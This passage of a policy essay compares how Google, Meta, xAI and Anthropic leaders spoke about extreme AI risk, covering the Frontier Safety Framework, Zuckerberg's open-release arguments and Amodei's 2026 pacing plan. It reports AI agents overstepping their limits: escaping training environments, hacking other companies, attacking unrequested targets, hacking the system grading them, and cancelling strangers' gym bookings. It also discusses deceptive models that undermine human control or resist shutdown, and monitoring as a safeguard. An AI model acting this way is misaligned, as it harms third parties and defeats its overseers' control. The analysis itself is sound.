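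The new principles replace the list of exclusions with case-by-case judgement. Google kept part of the fourth exclusion by promising to remain consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also promised to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks. The old list applied that test only to technologies that might cause overall harm, and ruled out weapons and certain surveillance tools whatever their benefits. Google can now consider a weapons contract by weighing its benefits against its risks, though the change does not show that it had decided to accept one.

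The argument about democracies justifies dropping the ban on weapons better than it justifies dropping the limit on surveillance. A democratic government may need weapons to defend itself, and a company that wants democracies to lead can reasonably help, but it is harder to see why that government would need surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Amodei also wanted democracies to lead, yet Anthropic insisted on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons in its 2026 dispute with the defence department. Google could have kept similar limits without giving up its argument.

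Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called the decision a "dangerous precedent" in the organization's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a possible link, but Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the new administration.

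In the same post they announced a new version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which would now address "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". Hassabis had therefore signed a text that raised national competition and loss of control within a few paragraphs of each other. The company's messages did not divide simply into warnings from scientists and dismissals from businesspeople.

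### Google's advice on the AI Action Plan

Five weeks later, on 13 March, Google wrote to the White House about the planned AI Action Plan and this time left out loss of control. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), Google welcomed the administration's aim of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" and quoted Vance's Paris speech on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle". It argued that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" while ignoring the harm bad regulation could do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It welcomed the fact that this was starting to change under the new administration.

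Most of the submission is a list of requests:

- **Energy.** Google called a possible shortage of new electricity the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that the power demand of AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and asked for faster permits and more transmission lines.
- **Copyright.** It wanted to keep the exceptions, such as fair use, that let developers train models on copyrighted material that is publicly available. It said this did not significantly affect rights holders and spared developers long, unpredictable negotiations.
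- **Preemption.** It asked the administration to support a federal law overriding state laws on frontier models, because a patchwork of state rules would slow development.
- **Export controls.** It warned that the Biden administration's rules on AI exports placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, of which Google is one. Anthropic had asked for stricter chip controls a week earlier.

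Google still wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for dangers in which the government has special expertise, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluations would be voluntary. A developer would go through them once, with its own government, and other countries would accept the results. Google also cited progress towards AGI as a reason for new federal efforts to secure American leadership and national security, but the same forecast led Hassabis to worry that year about deceptive models.

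The submission is hardest to reconcile with Google DeepMind's work where it discusses responsibility for misuse. Google argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", yet Google DeepMind's safety framework is largely a plan for preventing customers and other outsiders from misusing its models. These positions are compatible, since Google may be willing to install safeguards but unwilling to pay damages when they fail. But it was asking the government to trust precautions for which it did not want to be legally liable. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found sensible ideas in the companies' submissions, along with long lists of risks for which they did not want to be liable.

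Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". Less than three weeks later, Legg said that AI should be regulated. The two statements are compatible if he meant rules for particular uses of AI, which Google accepted where necessary. But they would have given a senator very different impressions of what the company wanted. On its blog, Google summarised the submission without mentioning biological weapons or any other specific danger, and ended by quoting Vance again.

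### The dangers in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Its researchers set what the company calls critical capability levels by working out how a model could lead to severe harm, such as by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They then run "early warning" tests, with a safety margin meant to catch a model before it reaches one of these levels. If a model triggers a warning, the company plans how to protect the model's weights and limit what users can do with it.

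| Version | Dangers covered | Treatment of models that act against human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomous models, biological weapons, cyberattacks, faster AI research | Listed as future work |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; faster AI research; deceptive alignment | Two capability levels, with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning at the first |
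| 3.0, September 2025 | As in 2.0, plus harmful manipulation, with "misalignment" replacing deceptive alignment | Two capability levels, described as "illustrative only" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | One working threshold, with regular risk assessments once a model reaches it |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) treated every danger as a form of misuse. Even its autonomy level, at which a model could acquire money and run copies of itself, concerned what might happen if people misused such a model. Google DeepMind (2024) said the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models".

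Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added deceptive alignment, a different kind of danger in which the threat comes from the model itself. It defined this as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control", but did not say how likely it was. A model reaches the first level when it understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without further safeguards nobody can rule out that it will undermine human control. It reaches the second when monitoring its written reasoning no longer rules this out either, and for that level Google DeepMind could offer only further research. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the update came a week before the Paris summit. At the summit, Pichai did not mention loss of control.

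Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added the risk of models so good at manipulation that someone could misuse them to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The laboratory described its research on this risk as young. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a study of how to measure manipulation. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes on a subject, randomly assigned them to an AI model or a comparison without AI, and then checked whether their attitudes and behaviour had changed. In some of the AI conversations, the researchers had explicitly steered the model towards manipulation.

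*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the September 2025 announcement, described the risk more vividly than the framework itself. It said future models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations", while the framework refers more generally to models "undermining human control". Axios put the shutdown risk in its headline, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

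Google DeepMind's technical documents discussed extreme risk in far more detail than Hassabis could in an interview, but in a different tone. The wording became more abstract in places. In version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, the threshold for weapons was a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a "mass casualty event". In version 3.0 it was "additional expected harm at severe scale", which covers more cases but is harder to picture. Both versions say that the theft of a model able to automate AI research "could be catastrophic". Neither version 3.0 nor its successor uses the words "extinction" or "existential", although Hassabis and Legg had signed a statement about extinction. The list of dangers grew, while some of the commitments attached to it became weaker.

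By 2026 some of this language had appeared in Google's corporate documents. In its responsibility report that February, Google (2026) said it was focusing in particular on "agentic and frontier risks from increasingly sophisticated models". Agentic risks are those from AI that acts on a user's behalf. The report still mainly described the company as managing these risks well.

The most important change to the framework since 2025 received little publicity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, includes a threshold for loss of control, which had previously been only an illustration. Once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation to reach that threshold, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from Google employees using the model for sensitive work such as automating AI research. According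 to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only update without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added two short paragraphs to its September 2025 announcement. These mentioned new thresholds for "less extreme risks" but not loss of control.

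## Meta and xAI: companies that speak through their founders

Google's message depended on which leader was speaking, but at Meta and xAI the founder's statements have mattered most. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and signs its main statements on advanced AI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said far more about the dangers of AI than his company has. Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI, while Meta's leaders rejected the warnings of 2023 from the start.

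### Meta's early dismissals

Two weeks after the extinction statement, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the statement. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports LeCun's reasons. He had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected this to take many years. He called the fear that AI would take over "a projection of human nature on machines". He said people could switch off the data center that an AI system ran in, and that if developers found a design to be unsafe, "you just don't build it".

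LeCun compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He therefore opposed rules meant to stall AI research. The comparison is a fair argument against writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed, and Amodei later gave a similar reason for his caution about early legislation. It is less reassuring about the machines themselves, because an AI system, unlike a jet engine, might hide its faults during testing. LeCun also assumed that developers would recognise an unsafe design in time and that all of them would decline to build it.

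In July 2023, just after Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, told the BBC that such models were "in many ways" "quite stupid". He described them as giant auto-fill tools that guess the next word. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually* (Taylor, 2023) reports him saying that many existential warnings concerned models "that don't currently exist", which could think for themselves and reproduce. This argument was convenient for Meta because it implied that the model it was giving away was safe to share. It was also reasonable about Llama 2, but it would not reassure anyone for long if models kept improving.

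LeCun did not change his mind, telling the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta and began raising money for a company that would build AI systems that understand the physical world, according to Smith (2025). By then Zuckerberg had developed a different argument, which did not depend on advanced AI being far away.

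### Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power

Zuckerberg explained that argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He accepted that an AI system might do something bad, but said he stayed up at night "worrying more about an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government or a company. He thought concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as making it widely available.

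Zuckerberg's example came from computer security. A hacker who could travel back a year or two, knowing every software flaw found since, could break into almost any system. A very capable AI might give its owner the same advantage. But if many people had similar AI, defenders could also find the flaws and repair them. He saw free, downloadable models as a good way to keep attackers and defenders evenly matched.

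When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, Zuckerberg admitted he did not know. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training, and said a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to balance theirs. He conceded that people acting in bad faith would try to strip the safeguards from downloaded models. His candid answers left a large gap in the case for open release.

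Patel then asked how he would react if a model lied because it thought nobody was watching. Zuckerberg began with hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake, and wondered how anyone would tell them from deception. Although Patel had asked about a deceptive model, Zuckerberg said the form of deception that worried him most was people using AI to produce misinformation and spread it through networks like Meta's. His answer reflected years of dealing with foreign governments that tried to interfere in elections through Facebook, and he said he wanted to balance theoretical risks against existing ones. A year later, Hassabis called deception by models "incredibly dangerous".

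Zuckerberg also thought a runaway increase in AI capability was unlikely because chips and energy would limit it. He said Meta would not release a model if its capabilities changed so much that sharing it seemed irresponsible.

### Personal superintelligence

Fifteen months later, Zuckerberg described a much shorter timetable. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Clegg had played down existential warnings in 2023 because they concerned superintelligent models that did not exist. Meta now expected to build such a model, so Clegg's reason would soon no longer apply, but Zuckerberg did not return to those warnings.

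Zuckerberg discussed safety in only two sentences. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", without naming any, and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did describe a social danger, claiming that other developers wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on "a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help with their own goals.

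Fortune (2025) read the remark about open source as a sign that Meta might be preparing to share less. In 2024, Zuckerberg had already reserved the right to withhold models, so the change was smaller than it looked. But he had also said then that he was optimistic Meta could keep releasing them for the foreseeable future, and the letter included no such reassurance.

### The essay of August 2026

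On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that discussed extreme risk far more fully. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discussed (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta also resumed releasing open models that day, starting with Muse Glimmer. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) described a media campaign that emphasized the contest with Chinese rivals.

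In the essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complained that many AI developers' public discussion was "so filled with doom". He nevertheless listed cyberattacks, biological weapons, state surveillance and the loss of human control among the concerns that needed attention. His answer to all of them was what he called a balance of power:

1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
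2. If one person, company, government or AI system had a superintelligence and nobody else did, it would dominate the rest.
3. If billions of people had agents working for their different goals, the agents would check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy or a market.
4. The most dangerous course is therefore for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself, even if it does so in the name of safety.

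He illustrated the idea with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if both sides had one, justice would improve. The example works because both sides in a lawsuit have the same tools and a judge decides between them. In a biological attack, by contrast, the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to identify the disease, develop a treatment and get it to everyone in time, however clever their AI is.

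Zuckerberg said he approached this problem with humility. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He proposed tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and said Meta should change its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for harmful examples is a sensible way to deal with fraud or spam, but a poor way to deal with a pandemic, where the first example could kill a great many people. In January, Amodei had drawn the opposite lesson from the same historical record, that a single exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

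Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that any laboratory that did not give substantial computing power to a recursively self-improving AI system would fall behind. He said such a system might learn to get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else's AI combined. He proposed that companies build enough computing capacity to compete in self-improvement while using the large majority of it to serve people.

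This describes a race that no participant can safely leave, which is the usual argument for coordination. Zuckerberg partly accepted that argument, writing that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour.

He also proposed that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release met them, and he encouraged other companies to do something similar. He wanted developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems early. But he opposed any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month", because foreign models might overtake them. His one exception was that taking more time could be safer when American laboratories were several months ahead.

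### The refusal of a coordinated slowdown

Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and on 15 September Zuckerberg replied on X without naming him. He argued that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to act on its own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar view.

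Zuckerberg's first argument was that customers would avoid agents that were "misaligned with them" or ignored their requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its user wants. By this reasoning, a company that sells such agents will lose business to competitors with better ones.

His second argument was that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. His third was Meta's own example. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He added that companies should commit most of their computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated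 approach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that about ten days later he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination".

The delay of Muse is the best evidence Zuckerberg offered. Meta had launched the agent on 8 September with a permission system called Sentinel. When Muse suggests an action, such as buying something or changing a file, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service or period of time. Executives knew that people who have to approve every small step will start approving without reading, so the system asks mainly about sensitive actions, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The design is thoughtful, and by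 Zuckerberg's account Meta gave up months of sales to finish it.

But Muse is a consumer product that acts in its users' accounts, so its failures would first harm Meta's own customers, where commercial incentives for caution are strongest. The delay is weak evidence of whether Meta would stop training a more capable model while its rivals continued. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month advantage in AI was "incredibly valuable", which suggests that Meta would find it much harder to wait in that situation.

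### Harm to people who are not customers

The main weakness in the argument from customers is that an agent can harm people who never bought it, which economists call an externality. Buyers may not notice such harm, may even benefit from it, and have little reason to pay more for an agent that avoids it. 404 Media described an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's places. By Zuckerberg's standard, the agent was well aligned in one respect, since it got its user what he had asked for.

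More serious cases had already occurred. By the time of the August essay, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, according to Fortune (2026). The article quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asking what made Meta think anyone could control such systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI models that had escaped from their training environments carried out two of that summer's break-ins. Customers could not have rejected those models because none were using them.

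Zuckerberg's two incentives therefore work much better for some harms than for others:

| Harm | Would customers reject the product? | Would liability deter the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's files | Yes, since the user bears the loss | Somewhat, though each loss is small |
| An agent cancels strangers' bookings to get its user a place | Perhaps not, since the user gains | Weakly, since few victims would sue |
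| A model in training breaks into another company | There is no customer | Yes, if the victim can trace the attack |
| Someone uses a downloaded model to make a biological weapon | No, since the attacker wants the help | Poorly, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owns |

Meta has a partial answer. Liability exists largely to make companies pay for harm to outsiders, and any developer will take seriously the threat of a lawsuit from a hacked company with good lawyers. Zuckerberg also wrote in August that there are "important legal and safety boundaries" on what an agent should do for its user, so he was not proposing an agent that would break any law on request. If the gym had its own capable AI, that AI might have fixed the flaw in the reservation system before anyone exploited it.

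These replies cover ordinary harms, where victims survive, can find out who hurt them and can collect damages, but not extreme risk. A company cannot compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the threat of liability gives it no further reason for caution once the possible damages exceed what the company is worth. Open release also makes harm harder to trace, because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

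Meta's recent history also shows how slowly liability can work. In August 2026, according to The Express Tribune, the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. That is a large sum even for Meta. But if the states' allegations were right, neither the market nor the prospect of a lawsuit had prevented the harm, and Meta agreed to pay only after young people had been using the platforms for years.

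Zuckerberg's objection to concentrated power is more convincing than his faith in incentives. A few companies that agree to slow down together might entrench their lead, and they could keep using their best models internally while the public waits. Amodei himself had listed AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI. An agreement among developers would need to address that problem, and Meta would be well placed to insist on this if it took part. Meta's refusal mattered more as its models improved. By October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that they had reached the frontier and that a coordinated slowdown would fail if one major developer refused to join.

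### Musk joins the race

Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk had to explain why he was building something he considered so dangerous. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. Its signatories, about 1,100 at first, warned that these systems might already be on a path to a superintelligence that could threaten civilization. That June, Taylor reported that Musk had separately said AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and that there was a chance it would "go Terminator".

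Musk unveiled xAI in July, before the pause he had asked for would have ended. According to Taylor, he said the company aimed to "understand the universe" and to prevent human extinction. Musk thus presented the danger as a reason to join the race. Anthropic similarly argued that people who worry about AI need to work on the most capable models, but it made its case at length and admitted that building such models could make races worse.

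Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. This counts against the idea that he invented his fears to make his rivals stop while he caught up, though a critic could still say he wanted them to. He may also have concluded that nobody would pause and that it was better to take part than to watch. But even if his fear is sincere, adding another competitor makes AI safer only if xAI's approach reduces the danger by more than the extra competition increases it, and a mission to understand the universe does not show that it would.

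In 2024, Musk estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", which makes it harder to explain why he is building it. Few people would board an airplane with those odds. He could still defend xAI if he believed that someone would build the technology anyway, or that his company would reduce the risk. The estimate doesn't show how much xAI would reduce it, or compared with what alternative.

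xAI's own documents contain little of this alarm. By signing the Seoul commitments, the company accepted on paper that some models might be too dangerous to release, and it later published a safety framework. Yet it issued no warnings to match Musk's, as the Future of Life Institute found. The two facts are compatible, because a safety framework describes tests and safeguards and need not tell the public how likely a catastrophe is. Even xAI's comment on the Seoul pledges came from an adviser, Hendrycks.

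### Founders and their companies

Meta's position has been consistent with the beliefs of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He said on a podcast in 2024 that he feared concentrated power more than misbehaving AI. Meta published the same view on its website in 2026 and released an open model the same day. In 2023 Meta's leaders played down extreme risk partly because they thought superintelligence was far away. By 2025 Zuckerberg thought it was close, but the company remained just as opposed to slowing down, for a different reason.

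Musk's public warnings gave reason to expect that xAI, which later became SpaceXAI, would be unusually open about extreme risk, but the company's documents showed less concern than he did. Google also sent mixed messages, but there the differences were between its scientists and its corporate leadership. Musk runs his company and could have published his warnings under its name at any time. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg rejected it in terms consistent with Meta's August essay.

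## The calls to slow development in September 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a slowdown, which Musk backed and Zuckerberg rejected. Employees of the frontier companies had asked the US government in July to help prepare for a slowdown that might one day be necessary, but Amodei wanted one to start. By December, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into the company and said it was delaying its next model. Most of the rest of Amodei's plan still depended on other companies, Congress or China.

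### The employees' letter of July

Staff at several companies released their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In a copy of that day's list, 867 signatories are named and 267 are anonymous.

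The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the three-paragraph letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical tools or institutions to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools and institutions. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

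Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. He also quoted a count of signatures by employer:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
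| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The headcounts are rough, and people who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Still, support was about five times as common at Anthropic as at Google DeepMind, and it was strong among senior researchers.

Like the extinction statement of 2023, the letter was signed by people who disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who also signed was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to models that sometimes break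 out of a test environment or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the organisers had chosen it deliberately and were right to, because a blunter text would have had fewer signatures.

### Warnings in early September

In a statement on 4 September, state lawmakers went beyond calls for preparation and asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers, who were the lead sponsors of what they called the country's three strongest laws on frontier AI safety, argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" on 6 September, and its policy chief asked Congress for mandatory rules on 9 September.

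Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week. He complained that executives sound calmer in public than in private. He also accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Samuel Marks and Paul Christiano, both known for their research on AI alignment, also issued public warnings. Amodei published his essay within days of Coxon's resignation, but he gave two other reasons for it, both dating from the summer.

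### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

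Amodei's second reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, which Amodei attributed to the agents' limited abilities. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

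This warning was unusually specific for a chief executive. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate about a danger two to three years away. Now he named a mechanism, a date within a year and a rough cost. But he did not say how likely it was, and the forecast assumes that models will become more capable without becoming better behaved. Anticipating the reply that this was OpenAI's problem, he said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. He thought every developer should act as if the break-in had been its own failure.

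Amodei also explained why he was asking for a slowdown in 2026 when he had not signed up to the six-month pause that Musk and others requested in 2023. He wrote that a pause made little sense then because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk.

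This argument is a good answer to people who think a delay would only postpone the same problems. But people could also use it to put off a slowdown repeatedly, since next year's models will presumably be even more informative than this year's. Amodei would have to reply that the danger is now growing faster than the value of waiting, and his main evidence for that is the 6 to 12 month forecast.

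### The three steps

Amodei defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not want to halt training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
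2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

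The first step supports the other two because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and it has little reason to trust their word. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. ABC News reported that he compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which limited the possible destruction while leaving each side its deterrent.

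The comparison helps to explain why a rival might accept a limit but would reject a ban. It is less helpful on verification, because inspectors and satellites can count missiles, but the computers used for AI research look the same from outside whatever they are running. An agreement on speed would probably require China to let inspectors into its data centers and the United States to let Chinese inspectors into its own.

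### How the lead over China limits a slowdown

Amodei's concern about China keeps his proposal moderate. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. If American developers had a nine-month lead, for example, they could spend up to nine months on additional safety work before a Chinese competitor that had not slowed down caught up. If they needed two years, they would have to extend their lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

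Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), described the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chip controls would preserve the lead that a slowdown uses up. He had argued in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage".

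The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this underestimates how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. The disagreement is mostly about how difficult alignment is. Chip controls and a slowdown among democracies might provide one or two extra years but not ten, so an agreement with China becomes essential if alignment takes that long.

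### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace on the day Amodei published his essay. Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" on social media and saying OpenAI would admit them too, ABC News reported. Outsiders can later check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, although ABC's report gives no date for it. Endorsing a slower pace does not commit a chief executive to a rate of progress, a waiting period or a delay to any particular model.

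Altman later explained on X that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". The measures he had in mind included monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He said that these measures have significant costs but that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, according to ABC News.

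Altman's definition is clear but difficult to apply. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it "otherwise could" go, so the company could release better models at shorter intervals every year and still truthfully say it was pacing. Amodei's definition has a similar problem, since he also expected progress to "still seem fast". The evaluators matter so much because, without someone inside the company, the public can't tell whether a laboratory that says it has slowed down has done so.

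### Opposition from Trump, Sacks and Huang

Other prominent figures joined Zuckerberg in opposing the calls. David Sacks, who was again advising President Trump on AI by the end of the month, had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own or be suspected of seeking regulatory capture. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought, like Zuckerberg, that companies already had enough reason to make their products safe. Huang also had a commercial interest, because developers who train models more slowly may need fewer of his chips. Trump resisted new safety rules and wanted the industry to police itself. He treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

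Supporters of the slowdown had answers to Sacks. Experts told Nolan in July that a company acting alone would risk falling behind less careful rivals, which is why the employees had asked for government help. On the charge of ulterior motives, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew who had signed the July letter was sincere. He suspected that some critics preferred to doubt the signatories because believing them would be disturbing. He could vouch only for people he knew, and a sincere employee can work for a company that benefits from regulation. But Sacks's challenge was fair in one respect, since the companies could do some things alone. Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators on its own, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before improving safety.

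On 29 September, the president brought the two sides together at the White House. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new official term for AI, with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

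- systems that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

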